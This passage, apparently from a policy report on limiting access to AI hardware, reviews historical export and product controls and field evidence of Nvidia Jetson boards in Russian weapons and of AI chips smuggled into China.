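In an earlier shortage, retail memory prices more than doubled between 2016 and 2018, then fell by more than half as supply caught up with demand. This time the makers are trying to prevent the fall. Burke and colleagues report that memory makers are signing contracts of three to five years with their largest customers, and that Samsung plans to commit 60 to 70% of its capacity this way. The main downward pressure on prices comes from the Chinese maker CXMT, whose share of DRAM revenue rose by six percentage points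 in a year to 10%.

The shortage will therefore probably last through 2027 and may well run into 2028. Prices should fall eventually, but the contracts make a return to early 2025 levels less certain than in past cycles.

#### What it changes in the argument

Running a language model at home takes gigabytes of memory, so the shortage has made it more expensive, while better algorithms make it cheaper. If algorithms reduce memory needs as fast as Gundlach and colleagues found they reduce costs, about threefold a year, a 4.6-fold rise in the price of memory cancels about 17 months of that progress. If memory prices then rise by 31% or less in 2027, the cost of running a model of a given ability at home would start falling again. The shortage therefore seems more likely to delay the fall in cost than to reverse it.

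High memory prices also make renting computing power more attractive. Data-centre buyers are paying more too, but The Next Web's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026) describes increases far smaller than those on a 16 GB Raspberry Pi. Burke and colleagues note that Amazon expects hardware costs to push more customers to its cloud service. Cloud companies can keep records and refuse service, so high memory prices make some users easier to supervise, at least for a while.

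None of this helps much with cameras and drones. Sony's sensor needs no external memory, and the 1 GB Raspberry Pi 4 still costs $35, so a small computer and a camera that detects objects cost about $105 together. Hobbyists are also moving to simpler boards for small projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *16GB Raspberry Pi 5 hiked to $385*. A robot builder who started the forum discussion *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%* asked about AMD, Intel, Qualcomm and Rockchip as replacements.

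A high price is also a poor substitute for a rule, because it burdens schools and hobbyists as well as criminals, who can often afford it more easily. It doesn't affect devices that people already own, and even if smartphone shipments fall by 16.7% this year, as the research firm IDC expects, about a billion new phones would still ship.

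## Historical cases of controls on computers, cameras and consumer devices

Governments and manufacturers have tried several times to control electronics that were becoming cheap and common. The longest attempt was the American effort to keep fast computers from the Soviet Union, China and other rivals. Ordinary processors kept getting faster until they passed the legal limit, a problem that AI chip rules may also face.

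### American limits on fast computers

During the Cold War the United States and its allies restricted the sale of nearly all computers to communist countries. They worried mainly about nuclear weapon design, codebreaking and the tracking of submarines. In *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the US government, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) judged that these controls had worked very well, with few known cases of rivals secretly acquiring Western supercomputers.

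Personal computers made blanket controls impractical. By the mid-1980s factories around the world were making the machines by the million, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first generation, including IBM's PC-XT. Officials then used speed to separate ordinary computers from worrying ones.

From 1991, export regulators measured computer speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. They calculated this figure from a machine's specifications, so it showed the machine's theoretical maximum speed, not its speed on real work.

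*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the thresholds up to 2002. The first two figures in the table are the official definition of a supercomputer. The next six are the levels above which an exporter needed a licence to sell to a civilian buyer in a country such as China or Russia. The last three use a newer unit, the weighted teraflop.

| Date | Threshold | Increase |
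|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3 times |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | New unit |
| June 2011 | 1.5 | 2 times |
| September 2016 | 12.5 | 8.3 times, in more than one step |

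The threshold rose almost a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002, doubling about once a year. Until August 2000, military buyers in the same countries faced a lower threshold, which started at 2,000 MTOPS in 1996.

The government set its export threshold for computers by following the market. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, describes how officials chose the August 2000 threshold. They asked the industry what it would be selling within six months, heard that machines of 26,000 MTOPS would be common by early 2001, and set the threshold at 28,000.

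Such forecasts could be wrong. The 190,000 figure matched a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which the industry expected to sell widely, but IT World Canada reports that the GAO later surveyed ten companies and found only one with such a machine.

#### Deciding what a government can control

Goodman and colleagues argued that a threshold makes sense only if some important military problems require high-performance computers, rival countries have the skill to work on those problems, and something about the computers allows a government to control them.

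A control threshold has a floor, because rivals can easily get computers below some level of performance. The Stanford team put that floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to pass 16,000 before 2000. Military needs set a ceiling. One group of research tasks needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, including detailed weather forecasting, needed at least about 10,000. A threshold between the floor and the ceiling could do some good, but the team's forecast had the floor rising above both groups' minimums within five years.

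The team identified several features that make a computer hard to control:

- It is small enough to move easily and needs no special room.
- It is old enough for a second-hand market to exist, which took about two years.
- The owner can add processors without the maker's help.
- The maker has sold many of them. Companies estimated that they would lose track somewhere between 200 and several thousand units.
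- Dealers sell it, so no single company sees the whole path from factory to user.
- The basic version costs less than about half a million dollars, which a university department could spend on its own authority.

A gaming card has all of these features except the third, and its owner can simply buy another card.

GAO's *Export Controls*, from 1998, found that the study lacked evidence that computers were uncontrollable and had not examined how rival countries would use them for military purposes. The government had already relied on the study to relax the rules in 1996, and the number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. However, in 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) confirmed the Stanford study's forecast that machines above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997.

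#### How clusters overtook the threshold

The thresholds applied to individual machines, but in the 1990s engineers learned to link many ordinary computers into a cluster that worked on one problem. By 1999 they had built clusters from readily available parts with a combined rating of about 70,000 MTOPS, which GAO noted was two and a half times the limit the government set the following year. One such cluster was at a research centre in India, which was in the same control group as China and Russia. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective because they could not stop a rival from linking uncontrolled machines.

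This comparison overstates what clusters could do. The 70,000 figure is a sum of theoretical speeds, but a cluster working on a real problem spends much of its time passing data between machines. Goodman and colleagues noted in 1995 that the networks in clusters were 10 to 100 times worse than the links inside an integrated supercomputer. Clusters therefore suited problems that split into nearly independent pieces. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory also told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of the scheduling that a supercomputer maker's software would handle.

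Many military tasks did not need the fastest computers. GAO counted 172 military applications that had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The President's report to Congress had discussed 22 of them. The F-22 fighter was designed on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) concluded in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before, because it had become hard to find an application that strongly satisfied all three premises.

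In 2001 a commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommended ending all export controls on computer hardware. The commission wanted the government to protect specialised military software instead, according to Washington Technology's *Study* (2002). John Hamre, the head of CSIS and a former deputy defence secretary, argued that nobody could develop a new fighter with commercial code. Senators Fred Thompson and John Warner replied that ending the controls might let adversaries match American capabilities.

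The government kept the controls but narrowed them. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with a measure that gave more credit to specialised supercomputers:

weighted teraflops = sum over all processors of (trillions of 64-bit operations per second × weight)

The weight was 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, as the classic Cray machines did, and 0.3 for all others. An ordinary server processor of 2006 did about 10 billion such operations a second, so an exporter could put about 250 of them in one machine before reaching the limit of 0.75. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the change freed all but one of the 29 computers that had needed a licence since 2002. Later increases had the same aim,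 which the Federal Register's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* (2011) describes as keeping control of leading-edge computers while freeing older ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised the limit again, from 8 to 12.5.

#### What the controls achieved at the top end

The controls worked best on large machines that only a few companies made and that needed the maker's staff to install and maintain them. When a rival country got round the rules, American officials could sometimes get the machines moved or returned. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for Arzamas-16, its nuclear weapons laboratory, and agreed after two years of negotiation to move them to a commercial centre. A Sun Microsystems computer that reached a Chinese military research institute in Changsha in 1997 went back to the United States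 the same year.

Finding such cases depended on inspections, which were patchy. China allowed no checks on delivered computers before 1998, and by January 2002 there was a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for machines no longer fast enough to fall under the controls.

The controls did not keep China from building its own supercomputers. In November 2010 its Tianhe-1A became the fastest computer in the world, using more than 14,000 Intel processors and about 7,000 Nvidia graphics processors that American companies could legally sell to China. In 2015 the United States refused to let Intel supply chips to upgrade its successor, Tianhe-2. Chinese engineers designed a replacement chip and finished the upgrade two to three years late. Meanwhile another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, became the world's fastest in 2016 with processors designed in China.

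The refusal delayed one machine and gave China another reason to make its own chips. It is hard to know how much of that work China would have done anyway, since it had already funded processor design for years.

### The PlayStation 2

Japan briefly tried to control exports of the PlayStation 2. Sony launched the console there in March 2000, and the following month the trade ministry classed it as a product with possible military uses, reportedly because it processed images fast enough to help guide a missile. Anyone taking more than 50,000 yen's worth of the equipment out of the country needed approval. A console cost 39,800 yen, so a tourist needed approval to take out two but not one.

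Sony launched the PlayStation 2 in North America in October 2000 and eventually sold more than 150 million worldwide. Requiring an export licence made little sense for a product that Sony planned to sell in almost every country.

The ministry was right that the hardware was useful for more than games. In 2003 researchers at the University of Illinois linked 70 consoles into a cluster for about $50,000, and in 2010 the US Air Force built a supercomputer with about 1,700 PlayStation 3s. But skilled laboratories with other options built both machines, and nobody has shown that a rival's weapons programme depended on consoles.

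A year earlier, Apple had used a similar rule in its advertising. Its Power Mac G4 desktop was fast enough to fall under the American controls, so the company ran a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded the computer.

### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera forms a picture from the infrared radiation that warm objects give off, so it works in complete darkness. The most sensitive kind uses a small refrigerator to cool its detector to around −200°C. These cameras can detect a vehicle many kilometres away, but they are expensive and the coolers wear out.

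Uncooled thermal cameras use a microbolometer, a grid of tiny heat-sensitive squares held above a chip on thin legs. Infrared radiation warms each square slightly, changing its electrical resistance, and the chip turns the resistances into a picture. American companies developed the technology in the 1980s with military funding. Firefighters, electricians and building inspectors later bought the cameras in large numbers.

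The export rules are meant to separate these civilian uses from weapon sights and missile seekers by frame rate and resolution. Cameras that take no more than nine pictures a second are exempt from the main controls. At that rate, a car moving at 100 km an hour travels about three metres between pictures, which makes it hard to follow smoothly. Since 2009 the United States has also let exporters sell faster cameras without a licence to about three dozen friendly countries, provided the detector has no more than 111,000 elements, which is just enough for a 384 by 288 grid.

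American makers responded by selling cameras with reduced frame rates, even in the United States, because selling one version in every market was simpler. FLIR, the best-known maker, offered a phone attachment for about $400 that had 19,200 detector elements and captured 8.7 frames per second.

Chinese companies then entered the market. China does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of mostly Western countries that agrees on these limits. By the early 2020s, firms such as InfiRay were selling phone attachments for $200 to $300 that took 25 pictures a second with about 49,000 elements. That was almost three times the frame rate and two and a half times the elements, for less money.

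By then, the frame-rate limit hurt American products more than it kept anyone from getting a camera. It was still somewhat useful for the better detectors, because cooled detectors are much harder to make and fewer companies can make them, although some of those companies are also Chinese.

Since September 2023 China has required export licences for some infrared cameras made for drones. Cheap cameras are still easy to find, but the Chinese government now probably has the most influence over their supply. A similar change could happen with AI processors for small devices, since Chinese companies already design many of them.

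### Limits built into consumer products

Export rules restrict sellers, but some manufacturers have built limits into the product itself, as the proposed chip licences and usage meters would. Four examples of such limits varied considerably in how long they lasted.

#### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021 people were buying graphics cards in bulk to earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which paid them for doing a particular calculation, and gamers could not find cards in the shops. Nvidia designed its RTX 3060, released that February, to detect the calculation and run it at about half speed. In May it extended the limit to new versions of more expensive cards.

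Nvidia wanted to keep the goodwill of gamers, and it had just started selling separate processors for miners. Neither motive was very strong, because the company earned the same from a card whoever bought it.

The miners' motive was much stronger. If a card earned $6 a day at full speed, a plausible figure for that spring, the limit cost a miner with 1,000 cards about $3,000 a day. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, said it would not limit mining on its own cards. An error by Nvidia weakened the limiter within three weeks. Outsiders recovered part of the lost speed during 2021 and all of it by May 2022. Ethereum stopped using the calculation that September, and Nvidia soon dropped the limit.

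The limiter lasted about 15 months at most. It may still have helped gamers for part of that time, since it made the cards less attractive to miners, but the shortage continued through most of 2021.

#### Banknote detection

Colour copiers became good enough in the 1990s to worry central banks. The banks began printing a small pattern of circles on their notes, and copier makers designed machines to detect it and block copying. A group of central banks later supplied a more advanced detector for scanners, printers and image-editing software, and Adobe built it into Photoshop in 2003.

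Copier manufacturers voluntarily adopted technology that blocks the copying of banknotes because it cost them little and none wanted to be known for making the copier counterfeiters preferred. Few people noticed the restriction, since almost no honest customer needs to copy a banknote.

Banknote detection has remained in use for about 30 years. Some products have never included it, but this matters little because it was meant to deter casual counterfeiters with office copiers. Professionals use other equipment, and watermarks, special paper and raised ink still protect banknotes against them.

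#### Activation locks on phones

In September 2013 Apple added a lock that ties an iPhone to its owner's account. A thief who erases the phone cannot set it up again without the owner's password, because setup requires the phone to contact Apple's servers. Google and Samsung followed with similar locks, and California passed a law requiring anti-theft features to be on by default in phones made from July 2015.

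Officials reported in 2015 that iPhone thefts had fallen by 25% in New York and 40% in San Francisco in the year after the lock appeared. Thefts might have been falling for other reasons, but in early 2014 the New York police recorded fewer robberies of Apple products and more thefts of Samsung phones, most of which had no such lock yet. This is good evidence that the lock helped reduce iPhone thefts.

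The phone lock has held for 13 years because it benefits everyone except thieves. Owners want it, and makers use it to sell phones. A phone that can't connect to its maker's servers is of little use anyway. Thieves can still sell locked phones for parts, often abroad, so the lock reduces what a stolen phone is worth without making theft pointless. The London police recorded more than 100,000 phone thefts in 2024.

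#### DJI's no-fly zones

The Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's consumer drones. From 2013 its software used satellite positioning to stop them from taking off or flying near airports, and it later added other sensitive sites. After a DJI drone crashed on the White House grounds in January 2015, the company released an update that extended the restrictions to central Washington.

No American rule required DJI to build no-fly zones into its drones, but the company had good reason to do so, since one collision with an airliner could have led governments to ban its products. Most customers accepted the zones, and those with a legitimate need could ask DJI to unlock some of them.

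In January 2025 DJI replaced the software blocks that kept its drones out of restricted zones in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss, as it had done in much of Europe a year earlier. It argued that pilots should be responsible for where they fly, and that regulators now had their own tools, including a rule requiring drones to broadcast their identity and position. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that there was substantial evidence the zones had made aviation safer. The announcement came days after a consumer drone had damaged a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles.

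The maker chose to end the no-fly zones after about 12 years, although they still worked for most users. A voluntary control can therefore end without anyone defeating it.

### Conditions for a control that lasts

Across these cases, five conditions help a control last longer: few companies make the product, the user or the maker benefits from the control, the product needs an online connection, buyers have no uncontrolled substitute, and the control still serves its purpose despite some leakage.

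| Control | Few makers | Benefit to user or maker | Needs a connection | No substitute | Tolerates leakage | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest supercomputers | Yes | No | No, but needed the maker's staff | Until rivals built their own | Partly | Decades, with growing gaps |
| Mid-range computers | No | No | No | No | Partly | Each threshold lasted from a few months to a few years |
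| Uncooled thermal cameras | At first | No | No | At first | Partly | Until Chinese makers caught up |
| Mining limiter | Yes | Slight, for the maker | No | No | No | 15 months at most |
| Banknote detection | Yes | For the maker | No | Few buyers want one | Yes | About 30 years so far |
| Activation locks | Yes | For both | Yes | Yes, for a thief with a stolen phone | Yes | 13 years so far |
| DJI's no-fly zones | Yes | For the maker, until 2025 | Partly | No | Yes | About 12 years |

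Having few makers is not enough, since only two companies mattered in gaming cards in 2021 and the mining limiter still failed. A control can also work offline, as copiers do when they recognise banknotes. The benefit to the user or maker seems to matter most. Both controls still in use on consumer products have it, and DJI ended its no-fly zones when it decided it no longer needed them. Seven cases are too few to prove a rule, and the successful controls also restricted something that very few customers wanted to do.

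Any limit on running AI models faces a commercial problem. Many owners of gaming cards want to run these models, just as miners wanted to mine cryptocurrency, and a card that blocked them would lose sales to one that did not.

### Where the comparison with AI chips breaks

Data-centre AI chips resemble the big supercomputers of 1990 more than the workstations that exceeded the thresholds. Few companies make them, and buyers depend on the makers for software and support. The two periods also differ in four important ways.

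#### Commodity parts have not caught up in training

In the 1990s supercomputer makers switched to the same processors that workstations used, so any advance in one market soon reached the other. Gaming cards and data-centre chips still share some designs, but the best data-centre chips have much more memory and much faster links between processors. Faster links also distinguished the supercomputers of 1995 from workstations.

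By 2000, a cluster of ordinary computers had reached two and a half times the legal threshold. Nothing similar has happened in AI training, where Covenant-72B, the largest model trained over the internet, was trained with about a thousandth of the computation used for Grok 4.

#### The frontier has no fixed requirement

The task of designing the F-22 stayed the same while computers improved, so export controls soon could no longer block access to a computer powerful enough for the job. Controls on AI chips weaken in the same way when a government wants to block a fixed ability, but not when it wants to stay ahead of a rival's best models. Export officials reached a similar conclusion about computers in 2006, when they kept controls only on the highest-end systems.

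The US government raised its export-control threshold for all computers in 1999, when ordinary desktops reached it. When Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card exceeded the AI-chip threshold in 2023, the government kept the threshold and made an exception for chips not sold for data centres. This avoids decontrolling Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip along with the gaming card, but it depends on gaming and data-centre chips remaining separate products.

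#### Makers can now keep track of far more units

In 1995, computer companies tracked their machines through customer lists and visiting engineers, and thought they would lose track once there were between a few hundred and a few thousand machines. Nvidia's tracking tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, so a control that failed in the 1990s because nobody could find the computers might work on these chips.

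#### A single leak can matter more

A thief who gets past one activation lock has one phone, and a counterfeiter with an unrestricted copier can spend only as many notes as people will accept. But anyone with a suitable machine can run published model weights, so a control on gaming cards meant to prevent even one person from doing serious harm would have to work nearly every time.

Misuse of AI is also harder to detect than the copying of banknotes. Issuers print a pattern on protected banknotes for machines to detect. Generating a phishing message takes the same arithmetic as generating an ordinary business e-mail, so the processor has no such pattern to detect.

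Owners of gaming cards might accept a feature like the activation lock. A card that stopped working when its owner reported it stolen would protect an expensive purchase, and Nvidia could advertise it. The feature would give the company a way to identify consumer cards and disable them remotely, but it would not stop a lawful owner from running a harmful model.

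## Field evidence from weapons and chip smuggling

The war in Ukraine has tested controls on cheap AI hardware more severely than any consumer market has. Western governments have barred most advanced electronics from Russia since 2022, and Ukrainian investigators take apart recovered Russian weapons and publish what they find. Over the same period, the United States has tried to keep data-centre chips out of China while smugglers have tried to bring them in.

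### Nvidia boards in Russian weapons

In August 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence service announced that it had found a module from Nvidia's Jetson Orin family in the S-71 Monochrome, a new Russian air-launched cruise missile. The announcement (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, *War&Sanctions*, 2026) covered 35 foreign parts from several weapons, including a camera made by the Chinese company Honpho from a Geran-4, a jet-powered attack drone.

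*NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* (Leong, 2026) matches the markings on the missile's Nvidia module to the 16 GB Jetson Orin NX. Nvidia advertises up to 157 trillion operations per second for this module, so its total processing performance is at most 1,256, below the lowest threshold in the AI-chip rules. The missile carries a 250 kg warhead up to 300 km.

The intelligence service keeps a public database of foreign parts from Russian weapons. Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, reports that on 13 November the database held 6,377 component records, nine of which listed Nvidia as the maker. Most of the nine are for Jetson modules or processors. The table lists the weapons that contained the Nvidia parts, plus one reported by the New York Times.

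| Weapon | Type | Nvidia hardware | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zala and Zala T-20 | Drones, some for reconnaissance | Type not specified | In the database by November 2026 |
| Lancet | Attack drone that circles before it strikes | Type not specified | In the database by November 2026 |
| Klyn | Drone | Type not specified | In the database by November 2026 |
| V2U | Attack drone | Jetson Orin | Announced 9 June 2025 |
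| Shahed-136, or Geran-2 | Long-range attack drone | Jetson Orin, in a variant called the MS001 | Variant shot down in June 2025 |
| S-71M Monochrome | Cruise missile | Jetson Orin NX | Announced 12 August 2026 |
| Molniya | Attack drone | Jetson Orin | New York Times, 24 August 2026 |

Jackson points out that nine records do not necessarily mean nine weapons. A single record could represent one wreck or a part that the factory fits to every drone of that type. The share of records that name Nvidia, about one in 700, is therefore weak evidence of how many Russian drones carry its boards.

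The database is a poor guide to quantities because several biases affect which parts get into it. A drone that explodes on its target leaves less to examine than one that crashes in a field, and a search by manufacturer misses chips with their markings removed. The intelligence service also publishes its findings partly to press for tougher sanctions, and an Nvidia computer attracts more attention than a Chinese one. These biases matter much less to whether Russia can get the boards at all. Nvidia itself confirmed to the New York Times that the modules in the newspaper's photographs of recovered drones were Jetson Orins.

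### What the board does in a drone

The board turns pictures into steering commands. Suppose the camera takes 30 pictures a second and the drone flies at 30 metres a second, so it moves one metre between pictures. For each picture, a small neural network draws a box around every object it recognises. If the camera sees 60 degrees across a picture 640 pixels wide, a box centred 32 pixels to the right of the middle lies about 3 degrees to the right. The autopilot turns the drone until that offset is close to zero, and repeats the correction with the next picture.

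A Jetson has far more computing power than this needs, since even Sony's $70 camera with a built-in processor could keep up. The extra power lets the designer run a larger network, which can recognise smaller or partly hidden objects, and other software at the same time.

The same camera and board can support very different degrees of autonomy. They may only help the drone navigate when jammers block satellite signals, by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. They may follow a target that an operator has marked, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres. Or they may search for any object of a certain kind and steer towards one without an operator's approval. An investigator can't tell from the recovered hardware which of these the drone was doing. For this reason, the Ukrainian announcement about the Monochrome missile said only that the module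 "may indicate" the use of AI. Jackson cites a defence outlet's report, unconfirmed by Ukrainian intelligence, that the module guides the missile in its final approach.

The best evidence of autonomous targeting concerns the Molniya drone. On 6 July 2026 one exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, describes the drone as guided entirely by an experimental AI system. According to The Insider's account of the same investigation, operators sent the drone to that petrol station, and on the final stretch its software, which had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks, chose a target by itself. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded short of the target.

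People therefore chose the place, which makes "entirely" a little too strong. But the investigators say no person approved the final target, which is the decision that most worries critics of autonomous weapons. Jackson notes that the fact-checking site Snopes found no credible evidence against the report but did not rate it because nobody on the Russian side had confirmed it.

TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes a recovered Molniya that carried a camera and a computer but no visible control antenna. The missing antenna may be better evidence of autonomy than the computer, because without one no operator could have steered the drone after launch. Someone could still have loaded a picture of a chosen target beforehand, so proving that the drone selected its own target would require examining its software.

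Such a drone also needs more than hardware. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* stresses the need for new algorithms, large amounts of data, and long testing in different battlefield conditions. The failure in Zaporizhzhia fits that view, since the drone apparently had enough computing power to pick out a target but could not avoid a building. But this does little to help chip controls, because once an army has a working model, it can copy it to every drone at no cost, and the only hardware each new drone needs is a board and a camera.

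### How the boards reach Russia

Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, and Russian buyers have since relied on intermediaries. The most detailed account of these intermediaries comes from Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, which examined customs records from February 2022 onwards. TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026) reports that Yle found more than 300 companies that had sold Russian buyers at least $108 million of Nvidia products in total. Chinese exporters were prominent, and others were in Thailand, Serbia, the United Arab Emirates and Finland. Most of the goods were already under American or European sanctions when they shipped, and some of the buyers supply the arms industry directly.

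Most of the 300 sellers appear in the records only once. Nearly 80 have been on American or European sanctions lists. Sanctioning a company does little if it was never going to make a second sale, and a trader can register a new company in Hong Kong within days.

Yle's $108 million figure counts all Nvidia products, so it is not an estimate of spending on drones. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gives a price of $249 for the module in the V2U. At that price, $108 million would buy over 430,000 modules. The number actually bought must be lower, probably by a lot, because the records also include more expensive hardware.

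Reuters reported in 2024, using earlier customs data collected by the security nonprofit C4ADS, that about $17.6 million of Nvidia goods reached Russia through Hong Kong between August and December 2023. That is $3.5 million a month, whereas Yle's total averages about $2 million a month. The trade may have shrunk, or the two studies may have counted different goods. Some of the 2023 shipments contained the Jetson TX2, an older board that Ukrainians had already found in drones.

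Customs data also miss a lot. Over five months in 2024, an Indian pharmaceutical company shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia, 998 of which were listed in the records as containing Nvidia H100s. The servers were worth about $300 million, almost three times Yle's minimum total for all Nvidia goods, so that total evidently leaves out at least some Nvidia chips inside other companies' products. According to TechSpot, the exports were legal under Indian trade rules.

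Small boards are often shipped inside other products too. The V2U's Jetson came in a minicomputer from the Chinese company Leetop, and Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that most of the drone's other foreign parts were also Chinese. According to an earlier TechSpot article, some smugglers label the goods as consumer gadgets and send them in small parcels through shell companies in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore and Turkey.

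Nvidia says it sells Jetson modules to students, developers and start-ups. It told TechSpot in 2025 that if it found a Jetson distributor breaking US export controls, "we will cut off their supply". The company did not answer Yle's question about how it keeps its products out of Russia. Its promise may not stop indirect sales, because a distributor can sell lawfully to a Chinese computer maker, which sells to a trader, who sells to a Russian factory. Each seller may know only its own customer, and Nvidia's distributor may have broken no rule.

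### Sanctions on common parts

Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*, observes that governments control AI accelerators but not the hardware that can run models locally. This is true of the AI-chip rules, but sanctions on Russia cover much more hardware. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan share a Common High Priority List of 50 customs categories of goods that they believe Russia most needs for its weapons. The top tier consists of integrated circuits, including processors and memory, and lower tiers include digital cameras and the processing units of computers. The categories are broad, and the one for processors covers the controllers in both washing machines and missiles, so customs officers cannot treat every shipment as suspicious.

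Enforcement works best where prosecutors have jurisdiction over the intermediary. Helsinki Times' *Finnish firm linked to Russia arms exports under criminal probe* describes a company in eastern Finland that dealt in wooden art and tourism and had never exported anything before the war. Finnish Customs suspects it of sending Russia semiconductors, processors and connectors worth €2.7 million in 2022 and 2023. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* (2026) describes two more Finnish companies, from Yle's latest study. Prosecutors have charged the chief executive of one, Luminor, with violating sanctions. The owner of the other, Finnlife, denies violating sanctions.

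These cases seem to have had some effect in Finland. An earlier Yle investigation followed Finnish companies that supplied Russia with electronics, including cameras. According to the summary in Babel's *Yle*, their combined income doubled in 2022, and sanctions then cut deliveries significantly in 2023. Those companies' sales don't show whether Russian buyers went without or found another seller.

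Russian customs figures showed imports of Intel processors falling by 95% in 2024. But the Russian computer maker Rikor said it had bought more than 120,000 processors that year, about 30% more than the year before. An industry executive suggested that import paperwork often left out the word "processor". A regulator who looked only at the customs figures would have thought the sanctions were almost completely successful.

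Sanctions have raised prices more clearly than they have cut supply. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices Chinese exporters charged Russian buyers for export-controlled goods rose by 87% on average between 2021 and 2024, against 9% for buyers elsewhere. The average covers many kinds of goods, so the increase for a Jetson may be very different. With an 87% increase, a $249 board would cost about $466. The increase would hardly matter in a cruise missile or in a Shahed, which costs tens of thousands of dollars, but it could discourage a factory from putting a board in its cheapest drones.

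There is little sign of long delays between a module's manufacture and its use in a Russian weapon. Investigators dated the Monochrome's module to March 2025, three years after Nvidia left the Russian market, and announced the find 17 months later. In that time the module crossed at least one border, and a factory built it into a missile that Russia then fired. So the boards in Russia's newest weapons are not left over from a prewar stockpile.

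Substitution has gone furthest in cameras and other simple parts, where Chinese products are cheap and good enough. Russian engineers still use Nvidia's Jetson boards even though Rockchip and others sell alternatives, probably in part because many ready-made computer vision programs run best on Nvidia hardware. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine takes the continued use of foreign parts as proof that Russia cannot fully replace them, but Jetsons may equally be so easy to get that nobody has needed to try. If tighter enforcement made them scarce, engineers would probably spend some months rewriting software for a Chinese board, and their drones might be less capable for a while.

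### Smuggled data-centre chips

For years Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, denied that anyone was diverting the company's chips to China. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) contrasts those denials with his closed-door testimony on 1 December, when he mostly claimed not to know or recall. Two days later, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the rules. Because Huang had so much reason to deny smuggling, his admission is strong evidence that it happens, but it doesn't show how much.

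In the largest criminal case, filed in March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with ties to the server maker Super Micro Computer over sales of about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that the group sent large numbers of the servers on to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in the spring of 2025, and set out thousands of non-working replicas to deceive inspectors. Prosecutors did not name Super Micro as a defendant when they filed the case.

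The servers that went to Russia through India cost about $270,000 each. At that price, $510 million would buy around 1,900 servers. If each held the usual eight chips, that would be about 15,000 chips in a few weeks.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If the allegations about spring 2025 are true, those shipments alone exceeded the low end of that full-year range, so the lowest estimates are probably too low for 2025.

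The effect of smuggling depends on the true number of chips. Ten thousand H100s in one place would be enough for a large training run, but they would add little to China's total computing power because it has lawfully bought far more. Several hundred thousand would be a serious breach of a policy meant to limit that total.

Epoch AI tried to get a firmer number by estimating the scale of chip smuggling into China in two ways. One estimate starts from allegations in 2024 and 2025 that chips were diverted on their way to a lawful buyer. Epoch AI lowered it to allow for false or exaggerated claims and raised it for cases that reporters and investigators missed. The other starts from the number of dealers reselling chips inside China and the volumes they handle. Smugglers must both divert and resell every chip, so the two estimates should roughly agree, and their ranges do overlap substantially.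 This agreement is only modest support, because wide ranges overlap easily and some of the sources describe both ends of the same deal.

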